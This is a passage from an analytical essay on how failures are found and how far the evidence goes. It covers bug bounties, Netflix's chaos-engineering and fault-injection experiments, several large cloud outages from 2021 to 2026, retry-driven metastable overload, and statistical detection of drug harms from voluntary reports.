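The short period between report and repair matters especially for judging bounties, because without the bounty the bug might have stayed in the software for years. If an attacker had a 1% chance of finding it each month, the chance would be about 6% over six months but 45% over five years. The real chance probably grows more slowly, because Atefi and colleagues found that rediscovery became less likely over time. They concluded that there is a limited pool of easy bugs that several people find quickly, while other bugs may stay hidden for a long time.

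Their comparison of Chromium versions suggests that removing easy bugs early reduces repeat reports. The stable versions, which the public uses, had about 6.5 times as many outside bug reporters as the development versions, and their bugs took about 6.5 times as long to fix. Both differences should have made repeat reports much more common in stable versions, but the rate was only about twice as high (8.6% against 4.3%), probably because testers had already removed many of the easy bugs during development.

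When people rarely rediscover the same bugs, attackers may be unlikely to find the particular bug a company has just paid for. But little overlap also suggests that many bugs remain, as in the earlier example of company testers and bounty hunters, and an attacker needs only one. A bounty then does less to protect users unless it removes bugs faster than developers add them.

There is little evidence about the vulnerabilities that attackers keep for themselves. A RAND study of 207 vulnerabilities held by a private research group estimated that outsiders would find 5.8% of them within a year. Herr and colleagues argue that this figure is too low, but they acknowledge that their own study addressed a different question. RAND's sample was meant to resemble what a sophisticated government might hold, and such a government may prefer bugs that others are unlikely to find.

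The most direct comparison uses bugs that attackers are known to have exploited. Atefi and colleagues found only 37 such bugs among 25,358 Chromium reports and 18 among 6,066 Firefox reports. The other reports may still have been useful, since prompt repairs may have prevented attacks and some attacks probably went unnoticed. In both browsers, attackers most often exploited a kind of memory error that outsiders often report, so bounty hunters seem to search some of the right places. But XPConnect, the Firefox component with the most exploited bugs, rarely appeared in outsiders' reports. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, could test whether this gap matters by paying more for XPConnect bugs and seeing what hunters find.

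## Chaos engineering: breaking running systems on purpose

Unlike red teams, which imitate attackers, chaos engineers imitate accidents. They shut down servers or delay messages in a running service to find out whether its users would notice. This is a form of fault injection, or breaking part of a system on purpose to see how the rest responds. They run it as a controlled experiment, often on live traffic. Alvaro and Tymon, in *Abstracting the Geniuses Away from Failure Testing*, describe companies turning from formal methods to such tests because large cloud services are so hard to verify.

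### One experiment, step by step

Much of the published detail comes from the video service Netflix. Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues (2019), in *Automating chaos experiments in production*, describe a platform that its engineers built for these experiments. Their example concerns the bookmarks service, which remembers where each viewer stopped watching. If it fails, people should still be able to watch videos, though they may have to find their place again. The experiment has five steps:

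1. Choose a measure of normal service. Netflix counts how many videos start playing each second.
2. Predict that the measure will hold. Here, the engineers predict that videos will start as often as usual without bookmarks.
3. Inject the fault into a small share of live traffic. The platform picks 1% of active users at random and makes every request to the bookmarks service on their behalf fail.
4. Compare those users with a control group, another random 1% whose requests to the bookmarks service work normally.
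5. Stop if harm spreads. The platform receives new counts every second and ends the experiment early if too many viewers in the first group can't start a video.

The control group matters because viewing rises and falls during the day. Without it, engineers might blame the fault for a drop caused by people going to bed.

The blast radius of an experiment is the harm it could do if the prediction is wrong, including how many users it could affect. Netflix limits it by running experiments only on weekdays from 9 to 5, when engineers are at work to respond. It also limits the combined effect of all concurrent experiments to 5% of the traffic in each of the three geographical regions it operates from.

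Many of these experiments test fallbacks, the substitute responses that a service gives when something it relies on fails. For example, if Netflix can't produce personal recommendations, it can show whatever is popular. Fallbacks seldom run in normal operation, so a broken one can go unnoticed until it is needed. *Chaos Engineering* (Basiri, Behnam and colleagues, 2017) cites a study that traced 92% of catastrophic system failures to software that mishandled a non-fatal error.

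### What live traffic reveals

Netflix's engineers inject faults into the live system, even though using a test copy would avoid the risk of disrupting customers. Basiri and colleagues (2017) say the company can't reproduce its whole system, and argue that live experiments would be necessary even if it could, because simulated users behave differently from real ones and a copy may have different network settings.

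Some failures depend on how services interact. For example, a service may briefly return an error, and a cache in front of it may store the error as if it were a valid answer. Other services that make the same request then receive the stored error, even after the fault has gone. Testers who examined each service separately could easily miss this, and a test copy of the system would reveal it only if its cache and traffic were realistic enough.

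Live experiments also provide a better oracle, because viewers' own devices report whether a video started. But a small blast radius makes rare problems hard to detect. Suppose each group would normally start 60,000 videos, and the fault disables one brand of television that accounts for 0.1% of those starts. The affected group would lose 60 starts, but chance alone typically makes the two groups differ by about 350. Engineers could include more of those televisions, but that would put more of the risk on their owners, which Netflix has been reluctant to do.

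Counting errors instead of successful starts makes small groups more visible, but one device that fails repeatedly can produce a false alarm. Basiri and colleagues (2019) say they had to substantially raise the error threshold for stopping an experiment for this reason. The higher threshold reduced false alarms but allowed an experiment to do more harm before the platform stopped it.

### From GameDay to region-wide drills

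Large drills came before these small experiments. In the early 2000s Jesse Robbins, an Amazon manager who had trained as a firefighter, started GameDay, in which staff had to cope with a failure caused on purpose. Google began its yearly DiRT (disaster recovery testing) exercises in 2006. Drills can reveal weaknesses in procedures as well as in software. Engineers may find that the monitoring system they need for recovery is in the building that has just lost power, or that nobody on duty has authority to buy more fuel for the generators.

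Netflix's Chaos Monkey program regularly switches off randomly chosen servers during working hours, so a team whose service depends on a single server soon finds out. Basiri and colleagues (2017) report that all Netflix engineers came to routinely design for the loss of a server. If so, Chaos Monkey has probably prevented more weaknesses than it has found, and counting only the weaknesses it found would understate its value.

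Netflix then practised losing a whole region in monthly exercises called Chaos Kong. It can't switch off an Amazon region, so its engineers act as though one has failed and send that region's user requests to the others. This tests whether the remaining regions can take the load, but not whether anyone would recognise that a region was failing slowly or only in part. Facebook, which had its own data centres, went further and had turned off an entire one by 2014.

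Two real events tested Netflix's preparations. In September 2014 Amazon restarted many of the servers it rented out, to fix a security flaw. Netflix reported that the restarts affected 218 of the more than 2,700 servers running its main database, and that 22 of them did not restart successfully. Its software replaced them automatically and the service stayed up. Netflix gave much of the credit to Chaos Monkey, which it had been running on those databases. On 20 September 2015, a failure of Amazon's DynamoDB database disrupted many services in the Northern Virginia region. Netflix reported only a brief disruption and credited its Chaos Kong exercises.

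These events are better evidence than a successful drill, because Netflix did not choose the time or the fault. But both accounts come from Netflix, and neither shows what would have happened without the drills. A database that keeps several copies of everything should survive losing 22 of its 2,700 servers, unless the lost servers held every copy of some of the data. Companies that run regular drills have also suffered long outages from problems their drills had not covered.

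The later, smaller experiments found more specific faults. Some showed that a supposedly optional service was more important than its owners had intended. Others found badly chosen timeouts, the limits on how long one service waits for another. In one case, engineers added about 900 milliseconds of delay to a service's replies. The program that called it had a fixed number of threads, each able to wait for one reply at a time, and soon all were waiting. For example, ten threads can handle 500 requests a second if each takes 20 milliseconds, but only about 11 if each takes 920. The program rejected new requests and, for a while, gave every user the fallback. The timeout was far longer than almost any normal reply took, so the fix was to shorten it.

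Engineers found some other mismatched timeouts without an experiment, by displaying the settings side by side. A count of the faults that experiments find should exclude faults that could be found this way.

An experiment can also give false reassurance when the injected fault differs from the real one. Netflix made one service return errors and found that the rest of the system coped. But the experiment did not imitate what happened in a real incident, when none of that service's servers appeared in the directory that other services use to find them.

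When Netflix let teams design their own experiments, few used the platform regularly. Basiri and colleagues (2019) therefore wrote software to generate experiments automatically. It skips any test it classifies as unsafe, such as one on a service that has no fallback or whose failure engineers already know would hurt users. This is sensible on live traffic, but the platform therefore mostly tests services that engineers expect to pass, so a high pass rate is little evidence about the rest. A specialist also had to check each apparent weakness before reporting it, since false positives would have made other teams lose trust in the platform.

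### Choosing among 2¹⁰⁰ combinations

Starting the Netflix app involves around 100 services, according to InfoQ's *Failure as a Service*. If each can either work or fail, there are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. Testing them all at one experiment a second would take about 4 × 10²² years.

In a system of 100 services, engineers could test each service alone in 100 experiments, but a system with good fallbacks may break only when several services fail together. There are 4,950 possible pairs, 161,700 groups of three and about 3.9 million groups of four. Choosing combinations at random would waste most experiments on ones that can't hurt anyone. At Netflix, an engineer, Kolton Andrus, instead met each team, discussed what could go wrong and ran the tests by hand (InfoQ, 2016). Like a HAZOP, this method can find only failures that the people in the room think of.

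Lineage-driven fault injection, which Peter Alvaro and colleagues developed, chooses the experiments by working backwards from requests that succeeded. The "lineage" of a result is the set of services and data that produced it. A simplified version of an example from Netflix shows how the search proceeds:

1. A record of a successful start-up shows that the list of videos came from a cache. If the cache had failed, the list might not have loaded.
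2. The program makes the cache fail for a later request of the same kind. The list still loads, and the new record shows that two other services, a list builder and a group service, worked together to produce it.
3. The program now knows two ways to get the list:

list loads if cache works OR (builder works AND group service works)

4. To stop the list from loading, a failure must therefore affect the cache and at least one of the other two. The program tests those two pairs next. If users see an error, it has found a weakness. If the list loads anyway, it has discovered another fallback and adds that to the formula.

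Three services can work or fail in eight combinations, but the program needs to try only three: the cache alone and the two pairs. It never again tests the cache alone or with an unrelated service. For a real request, the formula is much longer, and a program called a solver finds the combinations that would make it false.

The method requires repeating a request with different faults, but Netflix had no way to replay its users' requests, so the engineers treated requests that used the same set of services as repeats of one another. They trained a classifier to predict that set from details of each incoming request, such as the type of device. To limit false positives, they recorded a bug only if more than 75% of the affected requests failed. After discovering that some injected faults stopped devices from reporting errors at all, they corrected the oracle to treat silence as a failure.

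*Automating Failure Testing Research at Internet Scale* (Alvaro, Andrus and colleagues, 2016) reports a trial on the start-up sequence. The program finished its search after just under 200 experiments and found 11 new critical failures that could have stopped people from watching videos. Several involved more than one service failing. The paper describes the results as preliminary, and an earlier presentation, *Monkeys in Lab Coats*, reported six critical bugs from 200 experiments.

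One critical failure for every 18 experiments is a high yield. The comparison with 2¹⁰⁰ overstates the saving, because nobody would try every combination. A more realistic alternative would be to test each service alone and then every pair, which would take 5,050 experiments. The first 100 of these, on single services, might have found some of the 11 failures. Alvaro and colleagues cite an earlier prototype that needed orders of magnitude fewer runs than random fault injection, but they did not compare the two methods at Netflix.

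Even a finished search could have missed failures that depend on timing, such as a slow reply arriving just after a restart, because the program treated each fault as either present or absent. The presentation lists the order of events as future work. A model checker can search different orders, but only in a model small enough to explore.

### What the evidence is worth

Two recent reviews show that much of the case for chaos engineering rests on practitioners' own accounts. One of them, *Chaos Engineering* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2024), analysed 96 sources, 47 of them blogs, industry reports and similar material. The most common kind of academic paper proposed a new tool or technique, usually without fully testing it in practice. The reviewers also found that many practices rely on intuition instead of standard procedures, and that there is little empirical research on how teams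 overcome obstacles to adoption.

Fossati, Di Penta and colleagues (2025), in *"Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!"*, reviewed 50 practitioner sources, 32 of them from the websites of companies with products or services to sell. They mainly classified what practitioners recommend and did not measure how many outages the recommendations prevented, although their subtitle includes the word "efficacy". Of the 50 sources, 35 discussed limiting the harm from experiments, but only 16 discussed running them on live systems as a principle. Several recommended test copies over live systems. Evidence from Netflix's live experiments may therefore not apply to much of what other companies call chaos engineering.

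Neither review reports a controlled comparison of outages with and without chaos engineering. Owotogbe and colleagues list many ways to evaluate an experiment, such as measuring response times and error rates while a fault is active. These measurements show how well a system handles that fault, but not whether finding it prevented an outage. Fossati and colleagues mention a cost-benefit analysis based on historical data, but several people who wrote it also helped create chaos engineering at Netflix.

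Published accounts probably make chaos engineering look more effective than it is, because of which companies adopt it and which results they report. A company needs spare capacity, good monitoring and skilled engineers before it will risk breaking its live service, and these would reduce outages anyway. Owotogbe and colleagues found that teams often resist fault injection because they consider it risky, so the most fragile systems may be the least likely to undergo it. Companies also have less reason to write about an experiment that caused an embarrassing outage than about one that went well. Comparing adopters with other companies would therefore exaggerate the benefit unless researchers could adjust for these differences.

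A large company could run a fairer test by choosing at random which of its teams start experiments first. Suppose 200 teams each have one serious incident a year on average. If chaos engineering prevented a quarter of them, the 100 teams that started first would have about 75 incidents in the next year and the others about 100. Chance alone typically produces a difference of about 14, so even this trial might need a second year to give a clear answer. To learn about sensitivity sooner, the company could plant known weaknesses, such as a fallback that doesn't work, in services whose failure would do little harm, and count how many the experiments find.

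## Large outages that drills did not anticipate

Facebook had practised shutting down whole data centres for years before it lost contact with all of them on 4 October 2021. Google and Amazon also have long histories of drills, and each had a large cloud outage in 2025. So did Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites. Each outage began when an ordinary event triggered a latent failure.

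| Outage | Duration | Latent failure | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 4 October 2021 | Nearly 6 hours | A bug in a tool meant to block dangerous commands | A maintenance command |
| Google Cloud, 12 June 2025 | 3 hours, with some effects for over 7 | Code that crashed on blank fields | A policy update with blank fields |
| Amazon Web Services, 19–20 October 2025 | 14.5 hours | A timing error between programs that update addresses | One of the programs running slowly |
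| Cloudflare, 18 November 2025 | Nearly 6 hours, the first 3 the worst | Software that crashed if a file was too large | A change to database permissions |

### Facebook: a command that cut every connection

A private network called the backbone connects Facebook's data centres. Facebook (2021) explains that during routine maintenance, someone issued a command that was meant to assess the backbone's capacity but instead took down all its connections. An audit tool should have stopped the command but failed to because of a bug.

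A safety feature then made the outage worse. Facebook's smaller sites run DNS servers, which translate names like facebook.com into numerical addresses. Each site announces to the rest of the internet how to reach its servers, and withdraws the announcement if it can't contact the data centres. This helps when only one site has a bad connection, because users can go to another. But every site lost contact at once and withdrew its announcement, so nobody could reach the DNS servers even though they still worked.

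Engineers couldn't repair the backbone remotely because the normal network and the separate emergency network were both down. Many of their diagnostic tools also needed DNS. The engineers had to travel to the data centres, where strict physical security slowed them down. According to Data Center Dynamics, employees could not even get into their offices.

Reports differ on how long the outage lasted. Data Center Frontier's *Facebook* gives more than five hours, *The Router Change That Deleted Facebook* (2026) cites Reuters for nearly six, and Data Center Dynamics gives seven.

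Facebook's regular "storm" drills took a service, a data centre or a whole region offline, but none had simulated the loss of the backbone. Engineers could have tested the audit tool separately by giving it known dangerous commands and checking that it blocked them. Facebook declined to tell Communications of the ACM anything more about the tool, so outsiders don't know whether anyone had run such a test.

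### Google Cloud: a blank field copied worldwide

Google Cloud uses a program called Service Control to check customers' requests against policies such as usage quotas. Google added new code to it on 29 May 2025, according to ThousandEyes, a network-monitoring company. Google released the code one region at a time to catch any fault before it reached everyone. But the faulty part ran only after a certain kind of policy change, and nobody made one during the release, according to Google's incident report, quoted by Willison (2025). The fault therefore reached every region undetected.

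On 12 June, someone added a policy that contained unintended blank fields. Google's database copied it around the world within seconds, and Service Control crashed repeatedly in every region. Google had not put the new code behind a feature flag, which lets engineers turn on code gradually. ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature* quotes Google as saying that a flag would have let it catch the fault in testing.

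Engineers finished rolling out an emergency off switch within 40 minutes, according to a copy of the report kept by Ventrata, a Google customer. In the us-central1 region, however, so many copies of Service Control restarted together that they overloaded the systems they depended on. TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage* (2025) reports that the other regions had recovered by 12:48 and us-central1 by 13:49. Pingoru's *Google Cloud incident* (2025) puts the total time until Google fully closed the incident at 7 hours 27 minutes.

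Switching off one region in Google's yearly disaster exercises would not have revealed this fault, because the other regions ran the same code and would have worked normally until the bad policy arrived.

### AWS: two programs updating one address

Other programs find Amazon's DynamoDB database through a DNS record that lists the machines handling its requests. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) explains that a program called the Planner regularly writes a new plan for this record. Three programs called Enactors, in separate locations, each put plans into effect, so that the others can continue if one fails. The outage began with this sequence:

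1. The first Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in force and began to apply it, but ran unusually slowly.
2. The Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor applied the latest.
3. The first Enactor, relying on its outdated check, replaced the latest plan with its old one.
4. The second Enactor deleted very old plans as part of its routine clean-up, including the one that had just come back into force.

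This left the record empty, so programs could no longer find DynamoDB in that region. It also left the system in an inconsistent state that stopped every Enactor from making further updates, and engineers had to repair it by hand.

AWS does not mention any GameDay drill that covered these programs. A drill that shut down the Enactors one at a time would probably have shown only that the other two could handle the work. The fault occurred only when two Enactors ran at different speeds. A model checker can find this kind of ordering error if someone models the programs.

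### Cloudflare: a file with too many entries

*Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025) describes a file that helps Cloudflare tell human visitors from bots. A database query produces a new version every five minutes, and Cloudflare sends it to every machine in its network. The file listed about 60 "features", or traits of a request, and the software had room for 200.

That morning, engineers began a gradual change to the database's permissions. The change let the query see a second set of tables, so it listed many features more than once. The new file exceeded the limit and the software crashed. (Prince says the file doubled in size, but doubling 60 features would give only 120, so the number of features must have more than tripled.)

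The gradual database update did not contain the damage, because each bad file still went to every machine. It also made the fault harder to diagnose, because only the updated parts of the database produced bad files. The network kept failing and recovering, so engineers first suspected an attack. They restored an older file at 14:30 UTC, about three hours after the failures began. Prince does not mention drills in his account. The fixes he lists include checking Cloudflare's own files as strictly as those from users, so a test file with 201 features might have been enough to reveal the weakness.

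### Do most outages follow this pattern?

A drill that removes a machine or a site tests whether the others can take over. In these four outages the others failed too, because they all received the same command, policy or file, or relied on the same record. Facebook's recovery tools also depended on the systems that had failed.

These cases are famous, however, and a comparable outage in 2026 fits the pattern less well. On 20 October 2026, one of the three zones in Google's London region lost power, and customers had problems for 6 hours 8 minutes. Google Cloud (2026) traces the outage back to a quarterly generator test six days earlier, which had found some problems. To repair them, staff disconnected one of the site's two main power feeds. A cable fault outside the site then cut the other. The generators should have started, but their controllers still detected voltage on the disconnected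 feed and registered the site as having power. The backup controller ran the same logic and failed in the same way. The batteries ran out within minutes.

The controllers are another example of redundant parts sharing a fault. Many drills imitate the loss of a site, but this loss still caused trouble in the other two zones. Some services, including the Bigtable database, switched over as designed. Others needed more capacity than those zones had, or depended on programs in the zone without power. Apigee, a service designed to survive the loss of one zone, had two of its three copies of some data in the zone that failed. A realistic drill might have revealed that, and Google now plans to expand its tests of a complete power loss. Another Google Cloud (2026) report describes a cooling failure that interrupted three services for almost 15 hours in July.

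A wider sample gives the pattern partial support. Gunawi, Hao and colleagues (2016), in *Why Does the Cloud Stop Computing?*, collected news articles and company reports on 597 outages at 32 internet services between 2009 and 2015. They found a cause for 242 of them. Some had several causes, so the total comes to 340:

| Cause | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Upgrades, bugs, configuration errors and overload | 170 | 50% |
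| Network failures | 52 | 15% |
| Power, storage, servers, other hardware and natural disasters | 59 | 17% |
| Other companies' or internal services, attacks and human error | 59 | 17% |

Network failures include both broken equipment and bad settings, so lost equipment or sites account for between about 17% and 33% of the known causes, and changes, bugs and overload for at least half. The categories don't show how many of the faults spread through a shared control system. The sample is also old, and the 355 outages without a known cause could have a different mix of causes. Power failures and natural disasters tended to cause the longest outages, so drills that imitate them may matter more than their share of the causes suggests.

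Mytton also quotes a study of incidents at Microsoft's Azure cloud service. Of the incidents caused by software bugs, 31% involved failing to detect or properly handle a broken component, the kind of failure that fault injection tests for. Another 21% involved programs that made different assumptions about data formats, much as at Google and Cloudflare, and 13% involved timing, as at AWS.

Neither survey can show how well drills work, because both count only the failures that got past a company's defences. Suppose a company has 1,000 machine failures and 10 bad configuration changes in a year. If its defences stop 999 of the machine failures and five of the bad changes from causing outages, it will have one outage from machine failures and five from configuration changes. The list of outages would make drills for machine failures look misdirected, even if those drills are why the other 999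 did no harm. To measure the benefit of drills, researchers would also need records of failures that users never noticed.

Many drills also fall short because they stop a component completely. *Gray Failure*, by Huang, Guo and colleagues, argues from experience with large cloud systems that major breakdowns tend to come from subtler faults, which the system doesn't recognise as failures. In the October 2025 outage, for example, AWS's support site switched to another region as planned, but it turned legitimate customers away because an account-checking program returned wrong answers instead of failing. The site was designed to bypass that program if it failed, so it would have passed a drill that simply switched the program off.

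### Metastable failure: overload that outlasts its cause

AWS engineers had restored DynamoDB's address by 2:25 a.m., but the wider outage continued for nearly 12 more hours. Part of the reason was a metastable failure, an overload that keeps itself going after its trigger is gone. Bronson and colleagues introduced the term in 2021.

Retries are a common cause of large outages. Suppose a server can handle 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 700. If an app gets no answer within one second, it sends the request again, up to three more times. The server can't detect which requests have timed out, so it processes every request in order.

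Now suppose the server freezes for five seconds. In the first second, 700 requests arrive. In the next, 700 new requests and 700 repeats arrive, and the rate soon reaches 2,800 a second. When the server starts working again, 9,800 requests are waiting, which is almost ten seconds' work. Each app has given up by the time its answer is ready, so it sends the request again. The server still receives 2,800 requests a second and can handle only 1,000, so the queue keeps growing even though the freeze is over and users are asking for no more than usual.

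Without retries, 3,500 requests would be waiting, and the server would clear them in about 12 seconds. Retries keep the queue from shrinking unless new requests fall below 250 a second, about a third of normal. Engineers must turn most users away or stop the retries until the server catches up.

A drill could easily miss this danger. If engineers froze the server for only half a second, it would still answer everyone in time and recover almost immediately. It would also recover from a five-second freeze at night, when it received 200 new requests a second, because even four attempts at each request would total only 800 a second. Netflix experiments only during office hours, so it may also miss failures that occur only under evening demand.

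At AWS, the overload affected the program that manages the physical servers behind EC2, its service for renting computers. This program holds a temporary lease on each server and needs DynamoDB to renew it. Many leases expired while DynamoDB was down. When it returned, the program tried to renew so many leases that the attempts timed out and went back into the queue. Customers could not start new machines. Engineers had no established procedure for this and tried several remedies before they limited incoming work and restarted parts of the program at 4:14 a.m. The program had recovered by 5:28, three hours after the original fault was fixed, but the backlog then slowed the system that connects new machines to the network.

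Gunawi and colleagues found similar overloads in their older sample. In one, a service returned after an outage and failed again when millions of users reconnected. In a milder case, Cloudflare restored the correct file, but waiting customers and repeated login attempts then overwhelmed its control panel until engineers added capacity.

### Whether drills shortened recovery

Defenders of drills can reply that drills also prepare staff to recover from outages, and Facebook's own account supports this. After engineers repaired the backbone, they still had to restart the services safely. Power use at individual data centres had fallen by tens of megawatts, and turning everything on at once could have overloaded electrical equipment and caused new crashes. Facebook says its storm drills had given staff the experience to increase the load carefully, and that services returned fairly quickly without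 another systemwide failure.

This is plausible, because engineers had practised that part of the recovery in drills, though never after a failure with this cause. But the claim comes from Facebook itself, just as Netflix's accounts of its drills come from Netflix, and there is no similar restart by an unpractised team for comparison. The drills also seem to have helped only at the end of the recovery. They had not prepared engineers to reach the data centres with both networks down, and Facebook does not say how much of the outage each stage took.

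AWS, in rough contrast, had no established procedure for the EC2 overload, and its engineers needed nearly two hours to find a remedy. Practice might have saved some of that time, though the systems are too different for a fair comparison. The Pragmatic Engineer, a software newsletter, complained that AWS's summary did not explain why the outage took so long to resolve. AWS is now building tests of how the program that manages its servers recovers, and Facebook said it would look for ways to simulate the loss of its backbone.

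## Detecting drug harms from voluntary reports

A drug can harm people for years before anyone notices, because many reactions look like ordinary illness. Companies test drugs in trials before selling them, but trials miss some harms, so regulators also collect reports of suspected reactions from doctors and patients. This practice is called spontaneous reporting.

### What a trial of 3,000 patients can miss

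Suppose 3,000 patients take a drug in a trial and none has a particular reaction. By the rule of three, the trial excludes only rates above 1 in 1,000. If 10 million people later take the drug, as many as 10,000 of them could have the reaction.

Trials are also short and select their participants, as *Characteristics of drugs safety signals that predict safety related product information update* points out. A six-month trial can't reveal a reaction that takes two years to develop, however many patients it includes. If only 150 of the 3,000 patients are over 80 and none of them has the reaction, the trial rules out only rates above 2% for that age group.

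An increase in a common illness is even harder to detect. If 1% of patients normally have a heart attack during the trial, we would expect about 30 heart attacks among 3,000 patients taking a placebo. A drug that raised the risk by a third would cause about 10 more in a group of the same size, but chance alone typically makes two such groups differ by about 8.

### From a patient to a database

Doctors, patients and manufacturers can report suspected reactions to the national regulator. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a database for drugs, FAERS, and runs one for vaccines, VAERS, with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Staff code the symptoms using a standard dictionary, so that "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" count as the same event. For serious reactions to vaccines, staff also try to obtain medical records.

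Many countries pass their reports on to VigiBase, the World Health Organization's database. It held more than 21 million reports, over 2.7 million of them received in 2019, according to *Leveraging the Variability of Pharmacovigilance Disproportionality Analyses to Improve Signal Detection Performances* (Khouri, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021). The oracle, the means of recognizing a failure, is the suspicion of whoever sends the report. Nobody could investigate every suspicion, so regulators use statistics to help decide which ones to examine.

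### The proportional reporting ratio

Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, compared the search for unknown hazards in these databases to looking for a needle in a haystack. Their ratio shows whether an event makes up an unusually large share of the reports about a drug. For example:

| | Reports mentioning the event | All reports | Share |
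|---|---|---|---|
| The drug | 20 | 1,000 | 2% |
| All other drugs | 500 | 100,000 | 0.5% |

The proportional reporting ratio is 2% / 0.5%, or 4. *Systematic analysis of echinocandin-associated adverse reactions using the FAERS database* gives the usual thresholds for a signal: a ratio of at least 2, at least three reports, and a chi-squared statistic of at least 4, which chance alone would produce less than 5% of the time. The statistic here is about 43. In a validation study, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) required at least three reports and a 95% confidence interval entirely above 1. The interval in this example runs from about 2.6 to 6.2, so the drug passes both tests, which means only that someone should investigate.

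Small counts make the ratio unstable. Suppose a new drug has one report of an event when we would expect 0.05. The ratio is 20, but one coincidence could explain it. Bayesian methods start from the assumption that most drugs and events are unrelated, and shrink the ratio towards 1 when there is little evidence. A simple version adds 0.5 to both the observed and the expected number:

- 1 observed, 0.05 expected: 1.5 / 0.55 = 2.7 instead of 20
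- 20 observed, 5 expected: 20.5 / 5.5 = 3.7 instead of 4.

The FDA's main algorithm does the same thing with a more elaborate formula, according to *A time-indexed reference standard of adverse drug reactions* (Harpaz, Odgers and colleagues, 2014). Shrinkage reduces false alarms, but it also lowers the score of a real reaction that only a few people have reported.

A ratio of 4 does not mean that the drug quadruples anyone's risk. The database doesn't record how many people take each drug, so 1,000 reports could come from 10,000 users or 10 million. *Comprehensive Analysis of Gastrointestinal Injury Induced by Nonsteroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs* notes that researchers therefore can't calculate how often a reaction occurs. The ratio also depends on what else people report. If a news story prompts another 1,000 reports of mild rashes from the drug, the 20 reports become 1% of the drug's total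 and the ratio falls to 2, although the drug is no less dangerous.

### Clots after the Johnson & Johnson vaccine

The FDA authorised Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine on 27 February 2021. On 13 April, US health authorities recommended a pause after six reports of clots in the veins that drain the brain, combined with a low count of platelets, the blood cells that help clots form. By then, Americans had received about 6.8 million doses. Shay, Gee and colleagues (2021) counted 17 cases of clotting with low platelets by late April in *Safety Monitoring of the Janssen (Johnson & Johnson) COVID-19 Vaccine*. The pause ended on 23 April, with a warning added to the authorisation.

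*Activation of coagulation and proinflammatory pathways in thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome* reports 60 confirmed cases by June 2022, or about 3.5 per million people given a first dose. Nine of the cases were fatal. At that rate, a trial would have needed to vaccinate about 850,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. The CDC also sent health surveys by text message to volunteers, and about 339,000 recipients of this vaccine completed at least one. At 3.5 cases per million, only about one of them would have had the reaction. Voluntary reports could come from anyone vaccinated, so regulators could observe a much larger population.

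The six cases were hard to find by counting reports. VAERS processed 13,725 reports about the vaccine in seven weeks, and 97% of them were not serious. Many suspected reactions also turned out to be something else. Of 79 reports of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, reviewers had confirmed four and were still examining four more.

AstraZeneca's vaccine caused a similar syndrome in Europe. By early April 2021, regulators had 222 reports of clots in the brain or abdomen among 34 million recipients. *Thrombotic Thrombocytopenia after COVID-19 Vaccination* says this might not have exceeded the normal rate of such clots, and that the low platelets were the peculiar feature. (The normal rates were annual, however, and the vaccine had been in use for only about three months, so the number of clots was more suspicious than this comparison suggests.)

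Manufacturers were also comparing the number of cases reported after vaccination with the number expected without it, for lists of illnesses chosen in advance. *The use of observed-to-expected analyses as a signal detection tool* (2025), written from an industry perspective, reviews the safety signals that the EMA's committee identified in 2021. All of them came from individual reports rather than these comparisons. The clotting syndrome wasn't on the companies' lists, but a doctor could report it even though no one had predicted it.

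### Narcolepsy after Pandemrix

More than 30 million Europeans received Pandemrix, a vaccine against the 2009 influenza pandemic. Nearly all the Finnish children who received it were vaccinated in roughly the last nine weeks of 2009. Narcolepsy, a chronic disorder that makes people fall asleep during the day, had previously affected about 0.3 in every 100,000 Finnish children under 17 each year. *Increased Incidence and Clinical Picture of Childhood Narcolepsy* reports that the rate rose to 5.3 in 2010, about 17 times as high.

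A Finnish sleep specialist, Markku Partinen, suspected a link between the vaccine and narcolepsy in December 2009, and neurologists discussed it the following February. But according to *Narcolepsy and H1N1 influenza immunology a decade later*, the suspicion became public only in August 2010, long after the vaccination campaigns had ended. Doctors noticed the harm too late to protect the children vaccinated in 2009. Narcolepsy was not among the events the EMA had encouraged countries to watch for.

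Nohynek, Jokinen and colleagues (2012) then checked the link in *AS03 Adjuvanted AH1N1 Vaccine Associated with an Abrupt Increase in the Incidence*, using the vaccination and hospital records of all Finnish children born from 1991 to 2005. The rate of narcolepsy was 9.0 per 100,000 person-years after vaccination and 0.7 without it, a ratio of 12.7. The vaccine led to about one extra case for every 16,000 children and teenagers vaccinated, so a trial would have needed to vaccinate about 48,000 to have a 95% chance of including at least one extra case.

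Publicity could have exaggerated the difference, because worried parents and doctors look harder for a disease they have read about. After the news broke, the average time from referral to diagnosis fell from 122 days to 42. Nohynek and colleagues therefore ended their main analysis the day before the news. When they included the rest of 2010, the ratio was 11.4, so the publicity does not explain the result. An English study later found a 14-fold increase in risk, but only about a third as many extra cases per dose as in Finland, according to *Reassessment of the risk of narcolepsy in children in England*.

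### Why heart attacks are hard to detect

Rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug, received the FDA's strongest warning because of a possible risk of heart attack. *Drug safety assessment in clinical trials* attributes the warning to combined data from trials. Diabetes makes heart attacks more likely, so doctors had little reason to suspect the drug when a patient taking it had one. The risk remains disputed, and the FDA relaxed its restrictions on the drug in 2013 after experts re-examined a large trial. The painkiller rofecoxib is a less disputed example. Its maker withdrew it in 2004 after a trial linked it to heart attacks and strokes.

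Even if doctors reported every heart attack, a drug that raised the rate of heart attacks by 40% would have a reporting ratio of roughly 1.4, well below the usual threshold of 2. By the same rough reasoning, an illness that becomes 12 times as common stands out even if doctors report few of the cases.

*An MCEM Framework for Drug Safety Signal Detection and Combination* measured how well the standard FDA score separates real reactions from false ones. Given one of each, guessing would rank the real one higher 50% of the time. The score would do so 58% of the time for heart attacks, 66% for stomach bleeding, 67% for liver injury and 69% for kidney failure.

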